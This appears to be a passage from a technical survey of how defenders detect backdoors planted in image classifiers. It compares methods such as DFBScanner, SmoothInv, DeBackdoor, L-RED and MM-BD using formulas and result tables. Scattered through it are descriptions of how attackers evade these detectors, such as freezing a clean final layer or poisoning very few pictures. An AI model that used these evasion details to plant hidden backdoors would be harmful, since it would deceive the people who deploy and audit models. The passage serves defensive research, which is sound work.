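The ranges cover four datasets with 10 to 43 classes and three kinds of trigger, at false-alarm rates of up to 5%. The source-specific results are impressive because Fu and colleagues made these backdoors harder to detect by also training on triggered pictures of other classes with correct labels. However, they set a separate threshold for each setting, using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. With a single threshold for all models, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

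Fu and colleagues found that FreeEagle did better with more classes, since an outlier is easier to recognise among more column averages. But if a backdoor has a single source, more classes also make the target's column average stand out less. With their figures of 0.01 for the backdoor's entry and 0.00001 for ordinary entries, the one high entry raises that average to about 25 times the usual value in a 43-class model, but only doubles it in a 1,000-class model. A defender could look at individual entries instead, but pairs of similar classes, like dog and cat, would then rank near the top.

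FreeEagle also does worse on models trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of cropping or flipping training pictures to vary them. An attacker can evade it by confining the backdoor to the early layers. Doing so reduced detection on traffic signs from 99% to 44%, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time.

### Weights in the final layer

DFBScanner (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*) runs nothing through the network. It examines only the final layer, which holds a list of weights w and a single number b, the bias, for each class. If the earlier layers extract a list of features f from a picture, the logit of class i is wᵢ·f + bᵢ.

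Suppose the trigger changes the features from f to f + δ. The target t beats the true class s if

(w_t − w_s)·f + (w_t − w_s)·δ + (b_t − b_s) > 0

The first term is negative because the picture's ordinary content favours s. Training must offset this by aligning w_t with δ or by raising the target's bias. Each triggered picture labelled t pushes w_t towards f + δ, so the update also includes some of the source's ordinary features. This would explain the raised logits that K-Arm's filter relies on.

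The trace varies between networks. The target may have a high average weight, a high bias or only an unusual spread. An earlier detector that used only the average weight caught 64% of the backdoored models in Yu and colleagues' tests, with 11% false alarms. DFBScanner has 62 available measures, including the length of a class's weight list and its similarity to the other classes' lists. It averages a selection of them into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with that of clean models. If the two differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the highest-scoring class as the target.

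| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90% | 7% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 98% | 7% |

Across 4,320 all-to-one backdoored models and 382 clean ones, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a smaller set of the same kind, FreeEagle caught only 38%, with a false alarm rate of 12%, so its published results may not carry over to other networks and triggers. DFBScanner did worse on two CIFAR-10 networks, catching 66% of the backdoors in CNN6, a small network, and 80% in VGG-16, apparently because the trace was spread across several final layers.

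The speed excludes the time spent on preparation, for which Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to select the measures and set the thresholds for each combination of dataset and network. A buyer with one unfamiliar model cannot do this. A model-sharing platform might not need this preparation, since the method also worked when the researchers compared many models for the same task with each other and nearly all were clean.

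How often the true target ranks first matters more for shortlisting. On 780 backdoored models, the best single measure ranked it first in 67% of cases on CIFAR-10, 94% on traffic signs and 89% on TinyImageNet, which is good recall for a shortlist of one class. But Yu and colleagues tested no source-specific backdoors, and a trigger that works only alongside stop-sign features may need a smaller change to the target's weights.

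An attacker who knows about the method can also take the final layer from a clean model, freeze it and train the backdoor into the earlier layers. This reduced detection to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The backdoor remained usable, unlike in the attack on FreeEagle, although its attack success rate fell by 8 to 9 percentage points.

### Where adversarial noise leads

Adversarial noise is a faint change to a picture, calculated from the model's gradients, that makes the model misclassify it. Untargeted noise lowers the score of the correct class without aiming for any other. If a backdoor makes the target class easy to reach, the model might tend to misclassify noisy pictures as that class, and the defender could count how many pictures it assigns to each class. This would take one run per picture, regardless of the number of classes.

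Some experiments support the idea. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that backdoored ten-class models assigned at least 40% of noisy images to the target class, while clean models spread them evenly over the wrong classes. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) suggests that the noise activates the same neurons as the trigger. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related signal for models that match images with text. It adds the same noise pattern to every image and selects the class whose share of predictions rises most.

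Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found the opposite. They applied untargeted noise to CIFAR-10 models backdoored with four kinds of trigger, and the target was among the classes the models chose least. For WaNet, which warps the whole picture, 1.03% of noisy pictures went to the target, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over the nine wrong classes.

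Their explanation is that untargeted noise pushes a picture over the nearest boundary between classes. The backdoor can reliably move almost any picture into the target class, but rarely through the smallest change that would alter the prediction. When Abad and colleagues aimed the noise at the target class, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of pictures for three of the four triggers, even at the faintest setting. However, targeted noise requires a separate run for each candidate class, and it may succeed by exploiting ordinary weaknesses in the classifier rather than the backdoor.

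The conflicting results may come from differences in training or in the noise. Sun and colleagues use the same noise pattern for every picture, which resembles a trigger more closely than separate noise for each picture does, so it may be more likely to activate the backdoor. Until someone establishes when the drift appears, a defender should not use it to drop candidates. In the WaNet model, a shortlist of the most frequent classes would have excluded the true target.

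### Naming a target or a pair

A signal that identifies only the target still leaves the source to find if the backdoor is source-specific.

| Signal | What it ranks | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logits over all clean pictures | targets | a few pictures per class |
| Logits over one source's pictures | pairs | a few pictures per class |
| Single neurons (ABS) | neurons, each linked to a target | one picture per class |
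| Intermediate layers (FreeEagle) | pairs in its table, but targets in its verdict | no pictures, but a threshold |
| Final-layer weights (DFBScanner) | targets | reference models for the same task |
| Untargeted noise | targets, unreliably | clean pictures |

Knowing the target class greatly shortens the search. In a 1,000-class model, it leaves 999 source-target pairs, which would take about three days at the 4.3 minutes per pair that Tao and colleagues measured on ImageNet, compared with about eight years for all pairs. A shortlist of 20 targets leaves 19,980 pairs, or about two months of work. But most signals for finding the target depend on the backdoor affecting many classes, so they are weakest when it affects only a few, which is when the search over source classes matters.

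The pair signals avoid that problem, but there is less evidence for them. Fu and colleagues measured how often FreeEagle flagged a backdoored model, but that rate doesn't show how often the highest entry in its table was the attacker's pair. Only the logit filter has been tested as part of a pairwise search on 1,000-class models, and only six of those models had a backdoor.

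## Ranking candidates by attack success and clean accuracy

A successful backdoor attack has a high success rate and leaves the model's clean accuracy high. A defender can use attack success to decide which class pairs to examine first, because it varies from pair to pair. Clean accuracy can't help rank the pairs, because it describes the whole model and is the same for every pair.

Attack success is useful for ranking pairs only if the search doesn't hold it near a fixed level. *Neural Cleanse* adjusts each trigger until the classifier assigns more than 99% of the pictures to the target class, and the pairwise detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis stops at 80%. Every candidate then finishes with a similar success rate, and the useful differences are in trigger size. To compare success rates, a defender has to give every pair a trigger of the same size and count how many pictures it moves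 to the target class.

### The same small patch for every pair

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, do this with square patches. For a pair (s,t), they take clean pictures of s that the model classifies correctly and cover the same corner of each with a patch w pixels wide. They adjust the patch's colours by gradient descent to raise the average probability of t, and then calculate

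ρ(s,t,w) = pictures of s that the model now assigns to t ÷ all pictures of s used

ρ is called the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. The patch widths range from 8% to 22% of the image's width, or 3 to 7 pixels on CIFAR-10. A pair's score is the average of ρ over these widths. For example, a planted pair with ρ values of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 1 and 1 scores 0.90. The detector reports a backdoor if the highest score exceeds a threshold, and names the pair with that score.

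The method is meant for triggers that are visible objects, such as a butterfly or a tennis ball, placed in different positions across the training pictures. The network responds to the object wherever it appears, so the defender can search for the trigger in any corner of the picture. Part of the object is often enough to trigger the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues cropped the attackers' objects to 64% of their size, the cropped objects still worked on 40% to 96% of pictures.

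Xiang and colleagues tested nine backdoored models, each with a single source class, and clean models for the same tasks, which had between 6 and 100 classes. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, and the attacker's pair had the highest score in all nine backdoored models. For the one trained on CIFAR-100, the detector picked the right pair, "road" to "bed", out of 9,900. *Neural Cleanse* detected two of the nine backdoored models. These results are good evidence that attack success can rank pairs, though they come from few models, and Xiang and colleagues left out ImageNet because classifiers are less accurate on it.

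Computing the score with five widths takes 49,500 optimisations for the CIFAR-100 model and would take almost five million for a 1,000-class model. The method is therefore no shorter than the full scan it replaces.

It may also miss triggers that always appear in the same place. Xiang and colleagues trained a model with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner. The trigger then worked on 99.7% of pictures when it was in exactly that position, 47.8% when it was one pixel higher, and 4.1% when it was in random positions. They see this as a weakness of the attack, which is fair for a sticker on a real object. But an attacker who edits image files can place the trigger precisely, and a defender who searches only the top left corner might find nothing.

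### Measuring success on new pictures

Xiang and colleagues measure success on the same pictures they use to design the patch, which overstates how well the patch works. A colour patch of 7 by 7 pixels has 147 adjustable values, so an optimiser can often find a combination that happens to work on a handful of pictures. In their tests, the backdoored and clean models were clearly distinguishable with more than ten pictures per class. With fewer, the clean model's success fractions rose quickly towards 1. They advise defenders with few pictures to lower the threshold, but this looks like a mistake, because a lower threshold would flag even more clean models.

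A better remedy is to find the trigger on some of the pictures and measure its success only on the rest. This test takes one pass through the network per picture, which is negligible next to the search, but it can change the measured success rate a great deal. In Tao and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the *Neural Cleanse* trigger from "gorilla" to "tench" worked on only 10% of new gorilla pictures.

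Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, take this idea to its limit with SmoothInv by searching for a trigger on one picture and testing it on others. A change that exploits a quirk of one picture should rarely work on others, but the real trigger should, because the attacker trained the model to respond to it on many pictures.

A search on one picture usually finds such a quirk. SmoothInv therefore makes 40 copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's predictions over them. Fragile quirks stop working under the noise, while a well-learned trigger still has an effect. The optimiser then changes the picture over 400 steps to raise the averaged probability of the target, keeping the total change below a fixed limit. Because the limit is the same for every class, trigger size can't identify the target,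 so Sun and Kolter use success on other pictures.

| Backdoored model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | SmoothInv | Same search without smoothing | *Neural Cleanse*, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, polygon | 38 | 100% | 88% | 36% | 12% |
| ImageNet subset, square patch | 2 | 54% | 88% | 54% | 16% |
| ImageNet, nine pixels | 1,000 | 99% | 99.5% | 84% | 0% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 1,000 | 80% | 99.5% | 85% | 0% |

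The table shows how often each trigger sent pictures to the true target. In two models, SmoothInv's trigger worked considerably better than the attacker's, so a recovered trigger's success rate does not estimate the original's. The recovered trigger's success rate can still identify the target, and in all four models only the true target had a high rate.

These figures are averages over ten starting pictures. For each picture, Sun and Kolter kept the most successful of eight combinations of noise level and size limit. A defender who did the same for every class would also raise the scores of classes with no backdoor. Sun and Kolter leave full detection to future work, so the false-alarm rate on clean models is unknown.

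SmoothInv also needs a starting image on which the backdoor works. Almost any image will do for an all-to-one backdoor, but for a source-specific one, both the starting image and the test images have to come from a source class. A defender who doesn't know the source would have to start from every class in turn, which again means searching all K(K − 1) source-target pairs.

A small test set can be misleading when there are many pairs. Suppose that in a clean 1,000-class model, a tenth of the pairs have triggers that work on half of all source pictures. With ten test pictures, each of these triggers has a 1.1% chance of flipping at least nine, so about 1,070 pairs without a backdoor would appear to have a success rate of 90% or more. With 30 test pictures, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

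### Searching without gradients

A supplier may let the defender run a model without revealing its weights. The defender then cannot compute gradients but can still measure how often a trigger succeeds. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole search on that measurement.

The raw success rate is a poor guide for a search because it changes only when a picture flips. A trigger can get much closer to working while its success rate stays at zero. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each triggered picture x, it calculates

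δ(x) = probability of the target − highest probability of any other class

smoothed success = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

where λ sets how closely the result follows the raw rate. Suppose λ is 10, and a change to the trigger raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 while the leading class falls from 0.9 to 0.6. No picture flips, but the smoothed rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.12, so the search knows that the change helped.

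Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 works best. With that value, the smoothed rate in the printed formula could never exceed 65%, but they count a trigger as a backdoor only above 95%, so the value cannot apply to the formula as printed. Their program may use logits instead of probabilities, and anyone who reimplements the method should check which it uses.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and at each step makes a small random change, such as altering a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that raises the smoothed rate. It also keeps some changes that lower the rate, many early on and fewer later, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger. Popovic and colleagues use 10,000 steps and 32 clean pictures, and search separately for each target class.

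To find a backdoor that works on one source class, the method takes all the clean pictures from a single class s, searches for a trigger that makes the classifier label them as target class t, and repeats this for the other pairs. The pair with the highest smoothed rate is the main suspect. Across four datasets with 10 to 43 classes and three forms of trigger, this caught 74% to 100% of one-to-one backdoors, with false-alarm rates of at most 4%. The tests overall went up to 100 classes.

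Searching a source-target pair should take about as long as searching a target, because both searches use 32 images. For patches on traffic-sign models, the search took about 60 seconds per target on a V100 GPU. At that speed, searching all 43 targets would take about 43 minutes, and searching all 1,806 pairs would take about 30 hours. Searching every pair in a 1,000-class model would take almost two years.

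DeBackdoor's results on handwritten digits show that a high attack success rate can occur without a backdoor. For most datasets and triggers, DeBackdoor separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but for patches on digits the area under the ROC curve was 0.90. Some of the planted patches measured 10 by 10 pixels on a 28-by-28 image. A search that allows patches this large can draw over the digit, and it found triggers with success rates near 100% even in clean models. Whenever DeBackdoor identified the wrong target in a backdoored model, it chose the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

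### Clean accuracy is the same for every pair

Suppose a defender multiplies each pair's success rate by the model's clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 91%, a pair with a success rate of 90% scores 0.82, and one with a success rate of 40% scores 0.36. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Adding clean accuracy to the score, or requiring a minimum level of it, doesn't change the order either.

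Clean accuracy is not much help in choosing between models. High clean accuracy shows that an attack would escape notice, but not whether one has occurred. In Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's experiments, clean models averaged 91.5% and the three groups of backdoored models 91.2% to 91.3%, while accuracy within each group varied by about 0.3 percentage points. In six of their nine attacks, the backdoored model was more accurate than its clean counterpart.

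Comparing the accuracy on each class across many models for the same task could be more informative, since it might reveal a drop like the one on speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' model. But a buyer usually doesn't have many such models to compare.

Clean accuracy can also become informative if the defender changes the model, for example by pruning (switching off) some of its neurons. If the backdoor relies on neurons that clean images barely activate, pruning those neurons should stop the trigger from working before clean accuracy falls. As pruning proceeds, the defender could compare each candidate pair's trigger-success curve with the model's single clean-accuracy curve and look for pairs whose success collapses early.

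Xiang and colleagues pruned their nine backdoored models this way, starting with the neurons least active on clean pictures. In seven of them, the attacker's trigger kept working until clean accuracy had begun to fall. The backdoor and the ordinary task evidently shared many neurons, so looking for an early collapse in attack success would not have revealed the planted pair in most of these models.

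### Subtracting the confusion that was there already

The most practical way to use clean behaviour is to count, for each pair, how many clean pictures of s the model already assigns to t. Even without a backdoor, some pairs have higher rates than others. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by adding a trigger to pictures and showing them to a model trained on clean labels. The model assigned 0.1% of the trucks to "deer" but 6.1% of the dogs to "cat". They conclude that success rates for different pairs are not comparable without this baseline.

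A buyer has no clean model to measure it on, but can count how often the suspect model makes the same mistake on pictures without a trigger. This suggests a score that uses both kinds of behaviour:

adjusted success = success rate with the trigger − share of clean pictures already assigned to t

This rule is an illustration and has not been tested as a detector. Suppose a defender has found triggers of equal size for three source-target pairs and tests each one on 50 new pictures of its source class. The numbers are invented, and the attacker's pair is "tractor" to "ambulance".

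| Pair | Assigned to t without the trigger | Assigned to t with the trigger | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky to malamute | 15 of 50 (30%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 66 points |
| Tractor to ambulance | 0 of 50 (0%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 points |
| Teapot to violin | 0 of 50 (0%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 22 points |

By raw success, the two similar dog breeds come first. After the subtraction they fall to second place, and the planted pair leads.

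The ranking depends on how the defender corrects for initial confusion. The model had already misclassified 15 huskies as malamutes, so the trigger could flip at most 35. It flipped 33 of them, or 94%, which puts the husky-malamute pair back in first place. The maximum achievable misclassification fraction also uses only correctly classified pictures, so there is no initial confusion to subtract for any pair. Subtracting the initial confusion is best understood as a penalty on similar classes, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

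That penalty causes problems when the attacker chooses similar classes. A backdoor from "husky" to "malamute" that worked every time would have an adjusted success of only 70 points. Such a choice is realistic, since Xiang and colleagues' attacks included one from "cat" to "dog" and another from "truck" to "automobile". The penalty also conflicts with K-Arm's logit filter, which treats a high score for t on clean pictures of s as suspicious. The two can be compatible if poisoning raises the target's logit without changing many predictions, but a defender who uses both should check that they don't cancel out.

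Small samples also affect the adjusted score. If the adjusted values in the table are the true rates and the defender has only ten test pictures, the dog pair would score at least as high as the planted pair about 14% of the time. In a model with 1,000 such lookalike pairs, about 48 on average would score higher than the planted one. With 50 test pictures, about one would.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for the same confusion, but they adjust the size of the trigger instead of its success rate. As their search enlarges the perturbation, they record its size and the share of pictures assigned to t at each step. For a pair with some initial confusion, that share is already above zero when the size is zero. They fit a curve to these measurements and extend it back to the point where no pictures would be misclassified. They use this curve to estimate how large a perturbation would have been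 needed to produce the initial confusion, and add that estimate to the final size.

Suppose a model assigns 15% of the pictures to t before any perturbation and 80% after a perturbation of size 0.6. If we estimate from the curve that going from 0% to 15% would have taken another 0.2, the corrected size is 0.8, which makes the pair look less suspicious. A pair with no initial confusion keeps its original size.

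This correction raised detection of single-source backdoors with a four-pixel trigger from 92% to 96%, or one more model out of 25. At a stricter threshold of 0.01, detection rose from 84% to 96%. The correction made no difference for the faint pattern over the whole picture. The detector raised no false alarms at either threshold even without the correction, so these tests cannot show whether the correction prevents them. The correction does not help with lookalike classes that the model rarely confuses.

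### A face-recognition model with 1,283 classes

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tested a success score on the same YouTube face data that Wang and colleagues used. The triggers were wearable items such as sunglasses, hats and false moustaches.

Their detector tests all 1,283 people as possible targets, without a shortlist. For each one, it inverts a rough trigger from clean pictures. Then, for each of 50 accessories, it finds the position and size that best match the rough trigger, pastes the accessory onto clean pictures, and measures how often the model classifies them as the target. If any accessory succeeds on more than 80% of pictures for any target, the detector reports a backdoor.

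In ten repetitions of an experiment on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute these false alarms to unintended backdoors, or natural triggers, in the clean networks. Such alarms are hard to avoid with so many classes. If the targets were independent, wrongly flagging about one in 1,850 of them would be enough to flag half of all clean networks.

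Raj and colleagues rank candidates by attack success alone and use clean accuracy only to check that their attacks would escape notice. Their networks with a single-object backdoor averaged 98.34% clean accuracy, compared with 97.86% for a clean network. SmoothInv, DeBackdoor and ranking by misclassification fraction also use attack success alone. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis come closest to combining trigger results with clean behaviour, but they rank by size.

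The comparison method in the same experiment skips the inversion and pastes each accessory at many positions and sizes. This could reduce computation, because a single pass through the network shows which class a picture is assigned to, and that result can be used for every possible target. Pasting one pair of sunglasses onto ten pictures of each person therefore takes 12,830 passes and measures that trigger's success for all 1.6 million pairs.

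Raj and colleagues tried this brute-force search only to identify the trigger for a known target. In 82% of the networks with a single-object trigger, the search found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of pictures. Their own method did so in 92%. When the trigger combined two objects, the search succeeded in 10% of the networks and their own method in 80%. A defender could use such a search to shortlist pairs with little computation, but only if the collection contains something close enough to the attacker's trigger.

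### Backdoors with low success scores

All these scores depend on searching for the right form of trigger. If the form is wrong, the true pair can score as low as the others. SmoothInv handles only patches, and Sun and Kolter say it doesn't work on warped or filtered pictures. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it searches a list of known forms and may miss a new one.

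The match does not have to be exact, because a backdoor usually also responds to triggers similar to the planted one. *UNICORN* (2023), a method for inverting several forms of trigger, relies on this, and DeBackdoor benefits from it too. LIRA, an attack that computes different noise for each picture, also leaves the model sensitive to a fixed noise pattern, which DeBackdoor can find.

Such substitutes may work less well than the original trigger, which makes it harder to set a threshold. On LIRA models with a single target, the best triggers averaged a smoothed success of 75% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on handwritten digits, compared with 16% for clean models on both. Ranking the models by this score perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but a threshold of 95% would have missed some of the backdoored ones on CIFAR-10. *BEAGLE* (2023), which builds scanners from examples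 of earlier attacks, sets the best threshold for each type of attack, such as a 70% success rate, but a buyer does not know the type in advance.

Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also poison so few training pictures that the backdoor works but leaves only a weak signal in the model. A harmless class with distinctive features can produce a signal just as strong as the true target's. The defender's ranking then puts that class first, even though the search has found a working trigger for the true target.

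Averaging attack success over all classes lowers the measured success of a single-source backdoor to about 0.1% in a 1,000-class model, even less than in the 43-class sign model. Measuring each source class separately can reveal the backdoor, but only if the search found the trigger, and a search on images pooled across classes will probably have missed it.

Reese and colleagues add that inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the picture. An ordinary-looking trigger is a particular problem for a score that subtracts clean confusion. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, some clean pictures may already contain sunglasses. The model then assigns those pictures to the target before the defender adds any trigger, and the subtraction lowers the planted pair's score.

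## Searching by target class without listing every source

A shortlist shortens the search by leaving out candidate pairs, which may include the true one. A defender can also merge candidates, so that one optimisation covers many pairs. *Neural Cleanse* does this by pooling the source classes, which is why it tends to miss source-specific backdoors. Some later methods also run one search per target but do not assume that the trigger works on every class. Another runs a single search for the whole model.

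### A weight for each source class

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, also pool the pictures of all other classes, but they give each source class a weight and let the optimisation choose the weights. Like their earlier pairwise detector, L-RED looks for a faint perturbation added to the whole picture. For a target t, let v be the perturbation, q_s(v) the share of clean pictures of class s that the model assigns to t after the defender adds v, and w_s the weight of class s. L-RED looks for the v and the weights that

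minimise ‖v‖₂, subject to Σ w_s · q_s(v) ≥ π, with Σ w_s = 1 and every w_s ≥ 0

where ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In their tests π is 0.9.

Equal weights give the ordinary pooled search, in which v has to flip 90% of all the pictures, while a weight of 1 on "stop" and 0 on every other source gives the inversion for a single pair. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the best weights put all the weight on the source that is easiest to flip. An exact solution would therefore match the smallest perturbation from inverting all K − 1 pairs for that target.

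The trouble is that the easiest source becomes apparent only once v is nearly right. L-RED therefore alternates between two small updates, starting from v = 0 and equal weights. The first moves v a short step in the direction that most raises the weighted average log-probability of t. The second recalculates the weights from the shares of pictures that now flip:

w_s = exp(q_s ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(q_c ÷ T)

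where the sum runs over all source classes c. This is the softmax function again, with shares in place of logits. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the leading class. At a high temperature the weights are almost equal, and as T approaches zero the leader takes everything. L-RED sets

T = −log Q

where Q is the weighted share of flipped pictures under the old weights. Q is small at first, so T starts high and falls as the perturbation improves. The search stops when Q reaches 0.9.

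Suppose the target class is a speed limit sign, the attacker's source class is the stop sign, and the defender has ten pictures of each of three possible source signs. The table shows made-up shares for an early update and a later one.

| | Stop | Yield | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: pictures flipped | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Early: weight before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Early: weight after | 33.3% | 35.4% | 31.3% |
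| Later: pictures flipped | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Later: weight before | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Later: weight after | 63.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

In the early update, Q is the plain average, 0.2, so T = −log 0.2 = 1.609. The exponentials are exp(0.2 ÷ 1.609) = 1.132 for "stop", 1.205 for "yield" and 1.064 for "no entry". Dividing each by their sum, 3.401, gives the new weights. "Yield" happens to be ahead, but its weight barely rises. In the later update, Q is 0.7 and T has fallen to 0.357, so the weights move towards "stop" much faster.

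If L-RED had simply chosen the leading class, it would have lost the real source in the early update. All the weight would have gone to "yield", so every later step would have used only pictures of yield signs and kept "yield" in the lead. The search would have ended with a large perturbation for a harmless pair, and the true target would have looked clean. Xiang and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights by gradient ascent, but small steps left the weights nearly equal and large steps gave too much weight to the wrong classes. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no way to tune the step size.

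### A lone source class in a large model

The high starting temperature prevents early mistakes, but it also makes it hard for the weights to settle on a single source class. Suppose a perturbation flips every picture from some source classes and none from the others. Each step changes v very little, so the weights can settle between noticeable changes. Under the two formulas, the weights then concentrate on the flipped classes only if those classes make up more than about 19% of all sources. With nine possible sources, at least two classes must flip. If only one does, its weight starts at 11% and settles at 18%, and the search continues to optimize for flipping the other eight. In a 1,000-class model, about 190 classes would have to flip.

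This calculation is idealised, and real backdoors usually cause collateral damage that helps the search. In ten models with a single source class, Xiang and colleagues found that this class received by far the largest weight on average, with some weight going to two other classes on which the attacker's trigger also worked well. But an attacker can train away much of this damage, as the TrojAI test teams did, and the L-RED tests include no such attack. On the positive side, the same effect should reduce false alarms, because a single lookalike such as "malamute" can't easily take all the weight in the search for "husky".

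Xiang and colleagues tested L-RED on 60 backdoored and 10 clean CIFAR-10 models. The two triggers were a faint pattern over the whole image and a four-pixel square. The backdoors had one, three or nine source classes, with 20 models for each number. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the correct target class.

| Search | Clean pictures per class | One source | Three sources | Nine sources | Clean models passed | Average time |
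|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 8 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 482 s |
| Pooled, equal weights | 8 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | similar to L-RED |
| L-RED | 8 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 556 s |
| L-RED | 2 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 155 s |

L-RED found all 60 backdoors with eight pictures per class and 56 with two, while the pairwise detector found 29 with eight. But eight was too few for the pairwise detector, whose detection rate had levelled off only above 25 per class in earlier tests. The results show that L-RED needs less data, but not that it would beat a pairwise detector with enough pictures. The 20 single-source models also cover only two class pairs, "airplane" to "truck" and "airplane" to "automobile".

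With eight pictures per class, L-RED was slightly slower than the pairwise scan, roughly as expected from the back-propagation counts. The time saving comes from using fewer pictures. It was largest on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where L-RED used one picture per class and took less than three hours, compared with several days for the pairwise detector. Those times are for a single backdoored model, in which 15 of the 99 other classes were sources. L-RED also did not flag the one clean CIFAR-100 model tested.

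One picture per class would probably be too few to find a backdoor with a single source, just as it is in a pairwise scan. Even with one picture per class, a 1,000-class model would need about 100 times as much computation as a CIFAR-100 model, because it has ten times as many targets and ten times as many pictures for each target. The scan would take up to about 12 days for pictures of the same size, unless the defender used a random batch at each step.

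L-RED also loses some information about the source, because it reports a target and the final weights are only a hint about which classes the attacker used. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding the same weights to the search for patch triggers but leave that to future work.

### The largest margin from any input

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do without source pictures altogether. For each class t, they look for the input that the model assigns to t by the widest possible margin:

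margin(t) = maximum over x of [ g_t(x) − highest g_k(x) among the other classes k ]

where g_k(x) is the logit of class k and x can be any picture with valid pixel values. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to change the pixels. MM-BD repeats this from 30 random starting points and keeps the largest margin. Since the optimiser builds the whole input itself, the defender needs no clean pictures and doesn't have to decide which classes might be sources.

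The method relies on the network overfitting to the trigger. Pictures of one class, such as birds, vary widely, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned picture and has to override whatever else the picture shows. Training therefore tends to make the trigger raise the target class's logit and lower the others unusually far. The search can use this effect without reproducing the trigger, so it doesn't assume that the trigger is a patch, a faint pattern or any other particular type.

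Wang, Xiang and colleagues give a short argument for a linear model, in which the logit of class k is u_k·x for a list of weights u_k. Suppose the model classifies every training picture correctly by a margin of at least τ. For a clean source picture x, and for the same picture with a trigger v added and the label changed to t,

(u_s − u_t)·x ≥ τ and (u_t − u_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two gives (u_t − u_s)·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone puts the target at least 2τ ahead of the source, twice the lead guaranteed for an ordinary picture. But the inequality holds only for source classes, and MM-BD measures the lead over all other classes. In an all-to-one backdoor, every other class is a source class. If the backdoor works only on stop signs in a 43-class model, the argument doesn't cover the 41 classes that are neither source nor target, so there is less reason to expect a large margin.

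When there are many classes, maximising the margin may cause fewer false alarms than maximising the target's logit alone. In a clean model trained on TinyImageNet, an input that maximised the logit of "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", so its margin was small. If many classes have such a neighbour, a harmless class without one has an unusually large margin and may cause a false alarm. Maximising the margin directly gives most classes a fairly large margin, so such a class is less unusual.

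MM-BD then fits a Gamma curve to all the margins except the largest, and reports a backdoor if the largest is too extreme for that curve. The pairwise detector does much the same with its perturbations. The table gives the results and the times on an RTX 3090 GPU. The backdoors had many source classes unless stated otherwise.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught | MM-BD time | *Neural Cleanse* time |
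|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13% | 90% to 100%; single source, 77% to 90% | 27 s | 308 s |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 10% | 73% to 100% | 37 s | 413 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 60% to 100% | 115 s | 800 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 503 s | 11,227 s |

The ranges cover different triggers, but TinyImageNet, which had the most classes, was tested with only one kind, a noise patch that worked on ten source classes. MM-BD took about 2.5 seconds per class on this dataset. At that rate, 1,000 classes would take 42 minutes. They would take about nine hours if the images were ImageNet's usual size and the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels.

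Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested single-source backdoors only on CIFAR-10 because, they say, a single class in the CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign data has too few images to poison successfully. That shortage limits attackers too, but such attacks are still possible on larger datasets, since Shen and colleagues had ImageNet models with source-specific backdoors.

### Other tests of the margin

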